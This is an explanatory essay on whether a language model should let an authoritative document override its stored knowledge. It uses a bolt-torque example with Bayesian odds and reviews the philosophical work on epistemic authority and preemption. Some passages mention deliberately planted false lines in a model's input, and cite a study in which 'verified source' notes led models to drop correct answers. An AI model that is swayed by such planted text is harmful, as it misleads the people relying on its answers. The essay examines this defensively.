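# Should a language model let an authoritative document replace its own reasons, or add it to them?

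## What is at issue when a document contradicts what a language model has learned?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on a very large body of writing, and it picks up many facts in the process. For example, a model given the words "The capital of Hungary is" will probably continue with "Budapest" (an example from Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026, *Memory vs. Context?*). The facts a model can supply without a document are its stored knowledge, which researchers usually call parametric knowledge, after the parameters, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

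People who use language models at work mostly give them documents to read as well. A supplied document is any text that a person or program places in the model's input for it to use, such as a company's price list or a web page fetched by a search tool. It often covers matters on which the model has no stored knowledge, but sometimes it contradicts what the model has stored, and the model still has to produce an answer. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from intra-memory conflict, in which the training texts contradicted each other about a fact and the model's answers are inconsistent even without a supplied document.

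Neither the document nor what the model has learned should always prevail, Fouilhé and colleagues argue, because either can be wrong. Argentina's footballers were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match has an outdated answer, and a line in the input about the final ought to override it. But a line in the input can also be false, and somebody may have planted it on purpose. Such lines can easily mislead models. When Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source", seven of eight models abandoned between 45 and 88 per cent of the answers they had got right without it.

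So a model needs some way of telling good documents from bad ones. Even if it has one and a document passes, there is still the question of what the model should do with its own stored knowledge on the point. Philosophers have argued over what a layperson should do with her own opinion once an expert has spoken, and their competing answers also apply to language models.

### The bolt and the manual

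Take an invented case. A technician servicing a pump asks a model how tightly to do up a particular bolt. The quantity she needs is the tightening torque, the turning force to apply with the wrench, in newton metres. With too little, the joint can work loose; with too much, the bolt stretches or snaps. The pump manual is in the model's input and gives 45 newton metres. The model's training points to 60. (Nobody should tighten anything on the strength of these numbers.)

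The 60 might come from general tables for bolts of that size, which are common on the internet, or from an older edition of the same manual. The 45 might be lower because this joint has a soft gasket, which the manual's writers knew but did not mention, or it might be a typing error. The technician doesn't see where either number came from, and the model may have no record of it either.

The 60 counts as stored knowledge if the model gives that figure when asked for the bolt's torque without the manual. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of conflicts in computer code, splits the input into a query and a context, and defines parametric knowledge as the model's response to the query alone. There is a conflict when the context contradicts that response.

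The test is worth running because a model can look deferential when it has no answer of its own. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this for 31 models, and several of the smaller ones could not name the author of any book in a set. When such a model repeats a false author from its input, it has not resolved a conflict, and neither has a model with no stored torque value that answers "45".

### How the manual gets into the input

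OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes the input as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs such as a search engine. The list also includes the model's own earlier replies. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's equivalent document for its Claude models, uses the term "operator" for roughly what OpenAI calls a developer. An operator is the company or person that deploys a model, usually inside a product, and writes its standing instructions.

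The manual could therefore reach the model in several ways. The pump's maker, as operator, could put it in the standing instructions, or the technician could upload it herself. The application could also search a library of manuals and add the relevant page to the input before the model answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) describes this method as a combination of stored knowledge and external retrieval that helps reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. It also describes conflicts between the two sources as a problem that current methods still handle badly. The printed figure is 45 in each case, but the label on the message and the person responsible for supplying the right manual differ.

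The labels don't settle how much to believe the 45, because they mostly concern instructions. OpenAI puts tool messages and quoted text at a level it calls "No Authority", so an order inside them does not bind the model unless someone higher up has delegated authority to them. Anthropic likewise wants Claude to treat instructions inside documents and search results as information. It asks Claude to use judgement about whether the contents are true. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be sceptical of a low-quality website.

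A torque value in a document is a claim about a bolt, not an order to the model. The document can be the best source on the bolt even if it has no power to command anything. The authority that matters here is epistemic authority, which a source has for someone who has good reason to think it is more likely than they are to be right on the question.

### Two policies, one answer

Say the model does have good reason to treat the manual as an epistemic authority on this pump. Under preemption, the manual's figure replaces the model's own reasons for 60, and those reasons no longer count towards the answer. Under the total-evidence view, the manual's figure is one more piece of evidence, probably a heavy one, and the model combines it with everything that supports 60. (Preemption began as Joseph Raz's idea about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski carried it over to belief.)

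A model can answer "45" under either policy, so the answer alone doesn't show which one it follows. Its confidence in that answer can differ between the policies, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 for certainly false to 1 for certainly true. Odds express the same thing as a ratio, the credence in a claim against the credence in its denial, so that a credence of 0.2 is 0.2 against 0.8, or odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a statement supports a claim. It is the probability of getting that statement if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence either way. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, their course notes for students at MIT, give the rule that connects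 the three:

odds afterwards = likelihood ratio × odds beforehand

For simplicity, suppose that 45 and 60 are the only candidates, and that manuals like this one print the right value 95 times in 100 and the wrong one 5 times. Before reading the manual, the model has a credence of 0.2 in 45 and 0.8 in 60. The manual prints 45, so the likelihood ratio in favor of 45 is 0.95/0.05, or 19. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 19 gives 19 to 4, so the model's credence in 45 rises to 19/23, or about 0.83.

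On the total-evidence view, the model answers "45" with a credence of 0.83 and keeps a credence of 0.17 in 60. Preemption leaves the model's prior odds of 1 to 4 on 45 out of the calculation. It is a thesis about which reasons count and doesn't specify a credence, but the natural one to use is the manual's reliability, 0.95. Bayes' rule gives the same figure for a model that started with no view about the bolt, because even odds multiplied by 19 are 19 to 1. The difference between 0.83 and 0.95 therefore comes entirely from the stored knowledge.

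The answer "45" is wrong about one time in six if its probability is 0.83, and one time in twenty if it is 0.95. At 0.95 the number alone may be good enough for the technician, but at 0.83 the model would do better to add that bolts of this size often take 60 and that she should check the part number. Which probability is right depends on where the 60 came from, and especially on whether the manual's writers had already taken it into account.

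The answers themselves differ if the stored knowledge is strong enough. With these numbers, a weighing model whose initial credence in 60 was above 0.95 would keep answering "60" after reading the manual, whereas a preempting model would still answer "45".

### What would change the answer

The policies also base the answer on different reasons, so they respond differently to new information. Suppose the model recalls another general table that lists 60 for bolts of this size. On the total-evidence view, the model's credence in 45 should drop a little if the table is independent of what it has already counted. On the preemption view, the credence should not change, because the manual has already replaced reasons of this kind.

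Other information bears on the manual itself. For example, the technician might mention that the pump on its cover is a different model from the one on her bench. This is a defeater, a consideration that removes the support a reason gave. In a standard example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, someone sees a widget that looks blue and believes it is blue, then learns that a blue light is shining on it. The widget may still be blue, but its appearance is no longer a good reason to think so. Likewise, the page still gives 45, but the likelihood ratio for this bolt falls to 1, and the odds go back to 1 to 4.

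Philosophers call that an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the reason is untrustworthy. A rebutting defeater shows that the claim is false, as a test would if the joint leaked at 45. Both policies can accept undercutting defeaters. Once the manual is no longer an authority on this pump, it can't replace the model's own reasons, and a model following either policy should return to 60. The policies disagree about rebutting considerations from the model's stored knowledge, which the total-evidence view counts and preemption sets aside.

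Some philosophers count a fact as a defeater even if nobody is aware of it. For a model, it makes more sense to count only what is in its input or its stored knowledge, because an unnoticed misprint makes the answer wrong but gives the model no reason to change it. Defeaters can also mislead. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book, and Tom's mother then swears that he was abroad and that his twin did it, but she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. A planted line announcing that the maker has withdrawn the manual would be misleading in the same way, and would remain a defeater only until something else defeated it.

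Suppose instead that the manual had "45.00" but the scan dropped the decimal point, so the text in the input gives 4,500 newton metres. An ordinary bolt that should be tightened to 45 or 60 would break long before that. A weighing model gives such a value almost no initial credence, so the value remains improbable even when a strong source supports it. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that affects one person in 200. A positive result on a good test multiplies the odds of having it by about 50, but the odds are still only 1 to 4. The odds that 4,500 is correct start far lower, so the weighing model should reject the figure and tell the technician that something is wrong with the page.

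This case is harder for preemption to handle. *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a review of Zagzebski's book, lists content-independence among her conditions: if the authority had believed something else, one would have had reason to believe that instead. Taken literally, this gives the model as much reason to answer "4,500" as it had to answer "45", and the model cannot use the stored knowledge that could have caught the error. No defender of preemption wants that result. The obvious reply is that a source that prints 4,500 is not an authority on this bolt. But recognizing this takes knowledge of bolts, so defenders must explain how reasons that do not count towards the answer can still count towards dismissing the manual.

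### "Belief" and "reason" in a machine

The terms "credence" and "reason" were developed to describe people. Here, a model's "belief" means what its answers and probabilities reveal, which leaves open whether models have beliefs in any richer sense. Anthropic similarly describes Claude in terms normally reserved for humans, partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts.

Experimenters can at least read a model's probabilities. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, put a statement attributed to a user or a document before a multiple-choice question and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes running the same model with and without the retrieved passages, and treats the model's stored knowledge as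 the prior (the odds beforehand) and the passages as the likelihood. Using that scheme, an experimenter could look for the move from 0.2 to 0.83.

Multiplying odds gives only a rough standard for judging a model's behaviour. The probability a model assigns to the next words is not quite its degree of confidence in a fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the phrasing of a question could shift a model's reliance on its memory by tens of percentage points, so the model may not have a single credence in a claim. This standard applies whether or not the network multiplies odds internally.

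"Reason" also has a thin meaning here. A consideration is a reason behind a model's answer if removing or altering it would change the answer or its probability. The explanation a model writes when asked why may not match these reasons. This definition also suggests how to tell the two policies apart from outside when both give "45". One can keep the manual fixed and compare questions on which the model's stored answer is firm with questions on which it is shaky. If the probability of the manual's figure is the same in both, the stored knowledge isn't affecting the answer.

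## What does it mean for an authority's statement to replace one's own reasons?

The idea of preemption was first applied to orders. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify someone in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, which he calls the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves its subjects because they act on their own reasons better by obeying it than by deciding for themselves.

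During a fire in an office building, a warden orders everyone on the fourth floor to leave by the east stairs. A clerk on that floor sits beside the west stairs and would much rather use those.

On Raz's dependence thesis, the warden should base the order on reasons that already apply to the clerk, such as her interest in getting out unhurt. An order meant to keep wet shoes off the west carpet would abuse the warden's position. The normal justification thesis explains why the clerk should obey. The normal way to show that someone has authority over other people is to show that they will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following that person's directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. The clerk probably will, because the warden has a radio and knows where the smoke is, and she doesn't.

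According to the preemption thesis, the order "should exclude and take the place of some of" the clerk's other reasons, rather than be added to all of them (Raz, quoted in McMyler, 2014, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*).

Excluding a reason is different from outweighing it. The nearness of the west stairs is an ordinary, first-order reason, to be weighed against other first-order reasons. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain first-order ones. Raz takes an order to be both a first-order reason to do as one is told and an exclusionary reason not to act on competing reasons.

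Suppose the nearness of the west stairs counts 5 against obeying, the width of the east stairs counts 2 in favor, and the order itself counts 4 in favor. A clerk who adds everything up gets 6 to 5 and obeys. If she then notices that the west stairs are also empty, which counts another 2 against, she gets 6 to 7 and disobeys. If the order is exclusionary, she disregards the west stairs' nearness and emptiness, however much they weigh, and obeys in both cases.

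The west stairs are still nearer, and the clerk can think about that on her way down and decide afterwards that the warden chose badly. On Raz's account, she may consider the excluded reasons but not act on them. The directive excludes only the reasons against following it, so she may still take the east stairs partly because they are wide.

Raz thought the same account covered expert advice. In his view, the point of a theoretical authority is to help people conform to their reasons for belief, and they get that benefit only if they let the advice "pre-empt my own assessment of the evidence", in another passage that McMyler quotes. This goes further than the rule for orders, since an assessment includes the evidence on both sides. There is a good case for this, because someone who adds a reason the expert has already counted can become too confident in a belief (the problem of double counting).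 An extra reason to take the east stairs doesn't create the same problem, since the clerk's action is the same with or without it.

### Zagzebski's four theses

Linda Zagzebski developed this remark about advice into a full theory in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She starts from what she calls conscientiousness, which *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017) defines as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Nobody can check their own faculties without using them, so everyone has to trust themselves to some extent. Other people have much the same faculties, so it would be inconsistent not to trust them too. A conscientious person will also judge that some of them are more likely than she is to be right about certain things.

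Her four theses describe what makes such a person an authority. One is content-independence, the condition that caused the problem with the 4,500 newton metres. Under the preemption thesis, the authority's belief is a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces one's other relevant reasons "and is not simply added to them" (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Under the dependency thesis, the authority should have formed the belief in a way that one would conscientiously consider worth copying.

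The justification thesis has two versions. In the first, the authority of another person's belief is justified by my conscientious judgment that I am more likely to get a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what she believes than by trying to figure it out myself. In the second, it is justified by my conscientious judgment that the belief I get from her is more likely to survive my own conscientious reflection.

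Raz's version requires that the subject really would do better by obeying, while Zagzebski's requires the subject to judge that she would. A patient who carefully checks a doctor's credentials and still ends up with a fraud could therefore satisfy Zagzebski's condition but not Raz's. For testimony, however, Zagzebski adds that the correctness of the judgment is what ultimately justifies deference.

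These theses can apply even when nobody says anything. In one of Zagzebski's examples, a person who doesn't know where a lecture is follows a group of people going to it. Their behavior is enough because it shows where they believe the room is. Zagzebski extends the account to thermometers and satellite navigation, since a conscientious driver may well judge that the device is more likely to be right about the route than she is.

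McMyler thinks this stretches the word "authority" too far. Raz treats authority as a power that people exercise by acting, typically by giving an order, but the people walking to the lecture haven't directed anyone to do or believe anything. Someone who copies a neighbor's gardening techniques isn't obeying the neighbor. Drivers may let a navigation device override their sense of direction, but they don't submit to it, and they can't make it partly responsible for where they end up. A person who tells someone something, by contrast, takes on some responsibility for the resulting belief.

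In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) concedes that the relationship between people adds something important, and that the power to give preemptive reasons isn't sufficient for authority "in its most interesting sense". But she points out that a person who knows better than I do already knew better before speaking. That person's reliability is what satisfies the justification thesis, and a device can be reliable too. McMyler doesn't deny that a device's reading can replace a driver's own reasons. He objects to calling the device an authority on that basis, so the disagreement leaves largely intact the claim that instruments can give preemptive reasons.

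### Keeping a reason without using it

Suppose a patient has a badly swollen ankle and suspects a fracture. A doctor examines it, looks at the X-ray and says it is only a sprain. If the patient lets the doctor's statement replace their own reasons, what happens to the swelling as a reason to believe the ankle is broken?

According to Zagzebski, preempted reasons "do not disappear and they are not ignored". They still support other beliefs, because preemption covers only the questions on which the patient judges the doctor more likely to be right. The patient no longer uses the swelling to judge whether the ankle is broken, but it is still a good reason to believe that yesterday's boot won't fit.

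A preempted reason can also continue to feel convincing. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, describes the replaced reasons as still present but rationally unusable, much as an optical illusion persists after one learns that it is an illusion. One of his examples is a rope tied tightly around the equator. Making the rope 12 meters longer would raise it an average of 12/2π, or about 1.9 meters, off the ground, whatever the size of the planet, but most people feel that the gap must be close to nothing. Someone who accepts the result on a mathematician's word may still feel that it is wrong. She has preempted successfully as long as she doesn't count that feeling towards her answer.

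The philosopher Trent Dougherty doubts that people can actually replace their own reasons with an authority's statement, and Zagzebski agrees that the psychology of preemption needs closer study. But her thesis is about what it is rational to do, and she accepts that someone who can't preempt when she should is to that extent unable to be rational. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), Christoph Jäger objects that preemption gives problematic results even when people can manage it, for example when they already agree with the authority and for the same reasons.

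### Where belief differs from action

Zagzebski applied an existing theory of orders to belief. Several of her critics, including some who accept preemption, think her version is missing something the original had.

McMyler worries that there may be no exclusionary reasons for belief. Taking the east stairs because the warden said so is something the clerk does, so there can be reasons for and against doing it. Belief doesn't seem to work the same way. A reason for belief bears on whether something is true, such as whether the ankle is broken. "Believing it's broken because of the swelling" isn't a claim that could be true or false, so nothing could be evidence for or against it. McMyler tentatively concludes that if preemptive reasons for belief have to be second-order reasons of this sort, there aren't any. Zagzebski doesn't address this point in her reply to him.

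Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, agrees with Zagzebski about preemption. He thinks people are often justified in believing on authority, and that this involves letting the authority's belief replace their own weighing of the evidence. But he rejects her explanation of why this is rational, which he says ignores differences between belief and action.

One difference is that a practical authority can create a new reason and an expert can't. Nobody had a duty to drive on the left until a law required it. But if a geologist has no good reason to think a slope is stable, her saying that it is gives others only a misleading reason to think so. Keren concludes that epistemic authorities transfer reasons and don't generate them in Raz's strong sense.

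Keren presents this as a point about Raz's "no-difference thesis", the claim that authority makes no difference to what people ought to do, which Raz rejects. Keren thinks the thesis is false of governments but true of experts. Zagzebski replies that it is false of both, since an expert's statement gives me a reason that isn't just more support for what I already had reason to believe. She calls Keren's contrast interesting but says it concerns what a responsible authority needs, not the position of the person who defers. They seem to mean different things by "no difference", but Keren's contrast holds either way. In practice, it means that a layperson who defers to an expert depends entirely on the expert's having had good reasons.

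The justification thesis has a related problem. Keren imagines Al, who knows he is ignorant about some question, and Sue, a sophomore who is slightly less likely to get it wrong. Suppose Al would be right one time in ten and Sue two times in ten. Al is more likely to get a true belief by believing Sue than by figuring it out himself, so he meets the condition as stated. But he clearly shouldn't believe her, because he couldn't defend a claim to know the answer by saying that his other methods were even worse.

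A person may always take the best available action. If Al had to choose one of two doors and Sue's guess was slightly better than his own, he would be justified in following it. Beliefs are different because Al can decline to have one. Zagzebski acknowledged in the book that the condition isn't sufficient without qualifications, but Keren complains that she doesn't say which ones. He suggests that a person must also be justified in believing that the authority has good reasons for her view, and Al has no grounds for believing this about Sue.

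The option of suspending judgment is also a problem for Zagzebski's main argument for replacing one's reasons instead of just giving the expert's view more weight. She borrows the argument from Raz, who argued that someone deciding whether to sell shares will make more mistakes if he mixes his own judgment with a better adviser's than if he simply follows the adviser. Keren points out that an investor who doesn't decide has in effect decided not to sell, whereas a person who suspends judgment has avoided a false belief. An expert is more likely to be wrong when a layperson independently disagrees with her than when they agree, so the layperson could avoid some errors by sometimes suspending judgment when they disagree.

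Zagzebski replies that the expert, too, can say "believe it", "believe the opposite" or "the evidence is inconclusive", and she thinks the layperson still does best by following the expert in all three cases. She adds, following William James, that the answer depends on how one values truth against error. Someone who hates falsehood more than she loves truth could reasonably withhold belief more often.

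This doesn't fully answer the objection. Someone especially afraid of error can preempt and still be more cautious by believing only very reliable experts. But she can't use her own disagreement with an expert to identify the risky cases, because that would rely on the reasons she is supposed to have replaced. Keren argued that this disagreement carries information.

### Trust as a reason not to take precautions

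Keren's own explanation of why believing on authority involves preemption starts from trust. Parents who hire a babysitter and install hidden cameras throughout the house don't trust her. To trust her, they have to see her trustworthiness as a reason not to take such precautions. Weighing all one's own evidence after somebody has answered a question can also be a precaution, against the possibility that the speaker is wrong. So trusting a speaker for the truth involves seeing a reason not to take this precaution, and a reason not to act on precautionary reasons is a preemptive reason.

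He supports this by comparing two speakers. Trevor says "Trust me" and makes a claim, and we believe it without considering the other evidence we have. Trevor can't then complain that we should have considered it, because that would take back his invitation to trust him. Esther intentionally gives us very good evidence for the same claim and expects us to recognize that she is doing so intentionally. If we believe the claim on that evidence alone, she can consistently tell us that we're right but should have considered our other evidence first.

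The same test works for advice about experts. If I tell a friend to take a doctor's word for something, I can't also criticize her for not weighing the evidence herself.

Trusting someone doesn't always mean treating them as an authority. A doctor may trust a patient's report of when her ankle pain started without treating her as an authority on ankles. For Keren, the difference is the strength of the preemptive reason, which is the reason to let another person's belief replace my own weighing of the evidence. When a trustworthy person tells me something, I can responsibly let her belief replace my own weighing, but it need not be irresponsible to weigh the evidence anyway. If she is an authority, weighing it myself would be irresponsible, so I have something like a duty not to. Zagzebski avoids the word "duty" but says she doesn't object to this view.

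The babysitter case is convincing about what trust involves, but it is less clear that a layperson must trust an expert in this way. A careful patient could treat her doctor as she would treat Esther, as a source of very good evidence, without obviously making a mistake. To show that she is mistaken, we would need an argument that using her own evidence makes her belief worse.

### An expert's verdict as a defeater

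In *Epistemic Authority: Preemption through Undercutting Defeat*, Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann give an argument of this kind that does not rely on Raz's theory of orders. They argue that learning an authority's belief gives a layperson an undercutting defeater, like the blue light shining on the widget, for her own use of the evidence. They call their position Defeatist Preemptionism.

The defeater can also concern a person's reasoning. In a case Grundmann discusses, neuroscientists discover that a certain pattern of brain activity goes with mistaken mathematical proofs. Someone writes down a proof, and the neuroscientists tell her that the pattern has just occurred in her brain. They haven't found an error in the proof, and the theorem may well be true. But she can't rely on the proof as she did before.

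A layperson can similarly learn something from an expert's verdict about how well she has handled the evidence herself. Grundmann defines an expert, relative to another person, as someone who judges more reliably in a domain by using its methods and information. An astronomer is better than most people at predicting when a comet will return, but no better at seeing it once it is in the sky. Within her domain, an expert has usually considered the evidence a layperson has and weighed it more skillfully, and a layperson who recognizes her as an expert has reason to believe this.

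The patient's doctor has watched her walk in and seen the swelling and the X-ray. He has a credence of 0.9 that the ankle is only sprained, which is odds of 9 to 1. The patient accepts this but then counts the swelling again herself. She thinks swelling like hers is three times as likely with a fracture as with a sprain, so she divides the odds by three, and her credence in a sprain falls to 0.75. She could also go wrong in the other direction by counting again the fact that she can put weight on the foot. If she thinks this is three times as likely with a sprain, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, and her credence rises to about 0.96.

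Grundmann's argument has two premises, which in this case are:

1. If the patient adds her own evidence to the doctor's verdict, her judgment will differ from the doctor's.
2. If her judgment differs from the doctor's for that reason, it is most likely irrational.

So if she adds her own evidence, her judgment will most likely be irrational. She may have counted something twice, included something the doctor knows to be irrelevant, or given something the wrong weight. She doesn't need to know which mistake she made to have reason to distrust the result, because she thinks the doctor's 0.9 is probably the right response to all the evidence, including hers. She therefore can't use her evidence to judge whether the ankle is broken. Like the warden's order, the doctor's statement does two things. It supports the belief that the ankle is sprained, and it removes the patient's other reasons from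 consideration.

This partly answers McMyler. Whether a widget's blue look indicates that it is blue is an ordinary question with a true or false answer, and so is whether the patient's reading of her own ankle is reliable. Evidence on such questions can stop her from relying on a reason without being a mysterious second-order reason for belief. According to a notice from the Social Science Research Council, Grundmann's book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* explains preemption through higher-order defeat, roughly defeat by evidence about how well one has handled one's evidence.

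The first premise works best for credences, because even weak evidence will shift a credence slightly but often won't change a yes-or-no judgment. Doctors also tend to say "it's just a sprain" without giving a number, so the patient has to guess what credence she would be departing from. Grundmann considers the related worry that laypeople don't know in detail how the expert assessed the evidence, and answers that a general idea of how experts treat evidence is enough. That seems reasonable for large departures, but "irrational" seems too strong for a shift from 0.90 to 0.89.

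The second premise holds only under three conditions, which Grundmann sets out. First, the patient must have no reason to believe that she has relevant evidence the doctor lacks. If she heard something crack when she fell and forgot to mention it, the doctor's verdict doesn't preempt that evidence. Second, she must have no reason to believe that the doctor's judgment rests on considerations from outside medicine. Third, she must have no reason to think that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer, as a blurred X-ray might if good radiologists disagree about it. Grundmann thinks all three conditions are normally met when a layperson consults an expert.

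On this account, the expert's statement replaces only the patient's reasons within the expert's domain. She can still use what she knows from elsewhere, for instance that several other doctors disagree with this one. Grundmann and Zagzebski disagree about when she can reject absurd advice, such as a doctor's order to take 4,000 pills an hour. Zagzebski would let her reject it because it is outrageous, but Grundmann requires a reason from outside the domain.

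He also allows, in a footnote, that a person may have only weak evidence that someone is an expert, perhaps because it is second- or third-hand. The supposed expert's verdict then only partially defeats her own reasons. In that case, the patient still has to give the swelling some weight and decide how much.

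## What does it mean to add an authority's statement to the evidence one has?

On the total-evidence view, every patient is in the position that Grundmann treats as an exception. She has to give the swelling some weight, however good her doctor is.

Holders of this view disagree about how far it goes. In a 2022 survey of the debate for the *Oxford Handbook of Social Epistemology*, Christoph Jäger describes Jennifer Lackey as uncompromising. She holds that preemption is never the right response to an expert and that the listener should always weigh the expert's testimony as evidence. Moderates like Jäger allow preemption in some cases, such as when the listener is clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. They object only to the claim that treating someone as an authority requires preemption.

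Experts sometimes overlook relevant reasons, which supports Lackey's view. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, he proposed to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly a different route at 5,500 feet, gave no reason and climbed into his plane. Bocheński followed him. The story suggests that the instructor hadn't considered Bocheński's reasons and that they were good. On Lackey's view, Bocheński could still have been right to follow, but his calculations should have left him less confident in the new route than a trainee who had made none.

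Constantin and Grundmann can answer some cases of this kind. They say a question leaves the expert's domain if a layperson has a method at least as good as the expert's for settling it. So a layperson who looks up at a clear sky and can't see the comet an astronomer predicted may trust his eyes. Jäger finds this odd, because the astronomer would also lose her authority if the layperson saw the comet. But she could still get credit for having answered the question correctly. Their answer doesn't cover Bocheński's case, though, because his method was worse than his instructor's and may still have turned up something the instructor had missed.

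Lackey's argument is about people raised in irrational communities. Someone brought up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are more likely to be right than she is, and preemption then takes away the reasons she could have used against them. Jäger replies that these leaders don't know better, so they aren't authorities on any definition that requires real superiority. He admits that his reply doesn't help people who pick the wrong authorities. Weighing the leaders' statements against their own reasons doesn't help these people much either, unless the community has left them some good reasons.

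### Weighing as averaging

Dougherty (2014), in *Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith*, explains how to weigh an expert's opinion against one's own. Expertise comes in degrees, so the more expert someone is, the more her opinion should count. Suppose Maria and I have the same evidence for a claim. Her credence in it is 0.8 and mine is 0.9, but I think her opinion should count twice as much as mine. My new credence is then the weighted average, (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.83. If her opinion should count only 10 per cent more than mine, the result is about 0.85.

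Zagzebski's account has a threshold instead of this sliding scale. She says that a small difference in reliability won't usually make someone an authority, so there must be a point at which I go from relying on my own reasoning to setting it aside entirely. Dougherty finds this jump strange. He can think of only two situations in which giving one's own reasoning no weight would make sense. In one, I am certain that I have no idea what I'm doing, but he thinks nobody should be certain of anything. In the other, I haven't started thinking yet, and I learn that someone else is so much better placed that investigating for myself would be a waste of time. Then I have no reasons to set aside, only a practical reason not to look for any. Dougherty suspects that preemption seems attractive because people confuse it with this second situation.

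A preemptionist would say that moving from 0.8 to 0.83 is the mistake Constantin and Grundmann warn about. On this view, Maria has already seen my evidence and is better at judging it, so my own reading of it should not move me at all. Dougherty's view holds only if my 0.9 carries some information about whether Maria has made a mistake, which it might if I am fairly good at judging the evidence myself. The worse I am at it, the less the two views differ.

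Dougherty's method works only when the evidence is shared, though he calls it fully general. Suppose Maria and I each start at even odds and look at entirely separate evidence, which takes her to 0.8 and me to 0.9. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies them, giving 36 to 1, or a credence of about 0.97. An average of our credences can't be higher than 0.9. So "weighing" can mean either multiplying odds or averaging credences, and the right one depends on how much of my evidence the expert already has.

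### When the authority agrees for the same reason

Jäger's best-known objection to preemption, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, concerns people who already agree with the authority. Say the patient thinks her ankle is only sprained because she can put weight on it, and the doctor agrees for the same reason. Under preemption, she should stop relying on her ability to put weight on it and rely instead on the doctor's opinion, even though she has just learned that her own reason was a good one.

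Preemptionists reply that keeping the reason would count it twice. Critics answer that "the doctor believes it's a sprain because I can stand" is a different reason from "I can stand", so the patient can use both. A numerical example shows what each side gets right. Suppose the patient starts at even odds between a sprain and a fracture and isn't sure what being able to stand shows. She thinks it equally likely that being able to stand is three times as common with a sprain as with a fracture, or that it is equally common with both. Her credence in a sprain should be 0.75 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so she settles halfway, at 0.625. She then learns from the doctor's agreement that the first is correct, and moves up to 0.75. If she treated the doctor's opinion as a second, independent sign of the same strength, she would move to odds of 9 to 1, or a credence of 0.9, which is too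 high.

So the agreement does support her belief, by showing that her reason is a good one, and she can take this into account without counting anything twice. But a preempting patient who adopts the credence of a doctor with only this evidence also ends up at 0.75. The example is awkward for preemption because of what her belief would be based on, but it doesn't show that her credence would be wrong.

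Jäger's alternative concerns understanding as well as credences. He calls it "Socratic", in contrast to Zagzebski's approach, which he calls "Hobbesian". A Socratic authority helps people see how their own reasons bear on a question, including which are weaker than they thought and which they have overlooked. Like Plato's Socrates, the authority may not know the answer. Jäger points out that most teachers would be disappointed if their pupils dropped all their own reasons and adopted the teacher's view. They want pupils to understand where they went wrong and where they were right.

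Zagzebski's account leaves some room for this, since she says preempted reasons don't disappear. A student can follow every step of a proof, see why each is there, and still accept the theorem because her professor vouches for it. If the authority only asks questions, they give no verdict that could replace the student's reasons, so preemption doesn't apply. The two accounts conflict only when the authority gives both an explanation and a verdict, and the student wants to use the explanation to decide how strongly to believe the verdict.

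### Dormandy's argument from unused reasons

Katherine Dormandy objects that a person who has good reasons and doesn't use them loses some of her justification. Epistemologists distinguish between having good reasons for a belief (propositional justification) and holding the belief because of them (doxastic justification). A juror who has heard overwhelming evidence of guilt, but believes the defendant is guilty because he looks shifty, has propositional but not doxastic justification.

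On a guided walk in the Alps, a botanist says that the purple flowers in the meadow are Bavarian gentians. One of the walkers has read about gentians beforehand and can see that the petals match. Dormandy argues that the botanist's word together with the petals supports the belief better than the botanist's word alone. Preemption tells the walker to rest her belief on the botanist's word alone, so it leaves her less justified than she could be. As Jäger's survey puts it in symbols, with p for the claim, a for the fact that the authority believes it and r for the walker's own reason:

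Pr(p | a and r) > Pr(p | a)

Dormandy limits this to informed amateurs, people who know a little about a subject that isn't too difficult for outsiders. She reasons that if the flowers are gentians, there should be evidence of it besides the botanist's judgment, and someone who has done some reading will probably find some.

Preemptionists again reply that this is double counting, because the botanist has seen the petals too. They are right if she reports a credence of 0.9 that already takes the petals into account, and she has judged them correctly. The petals then add nothing for the walker, and the two sides of the inequality are equal. But experts mostly say "those are gentians", which could express a credence of 0.75 or of 0.99. Petals that match the book usually make it more likely that her credence is high, so the walker can be a little more confident than someone who only heard the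 botanist.

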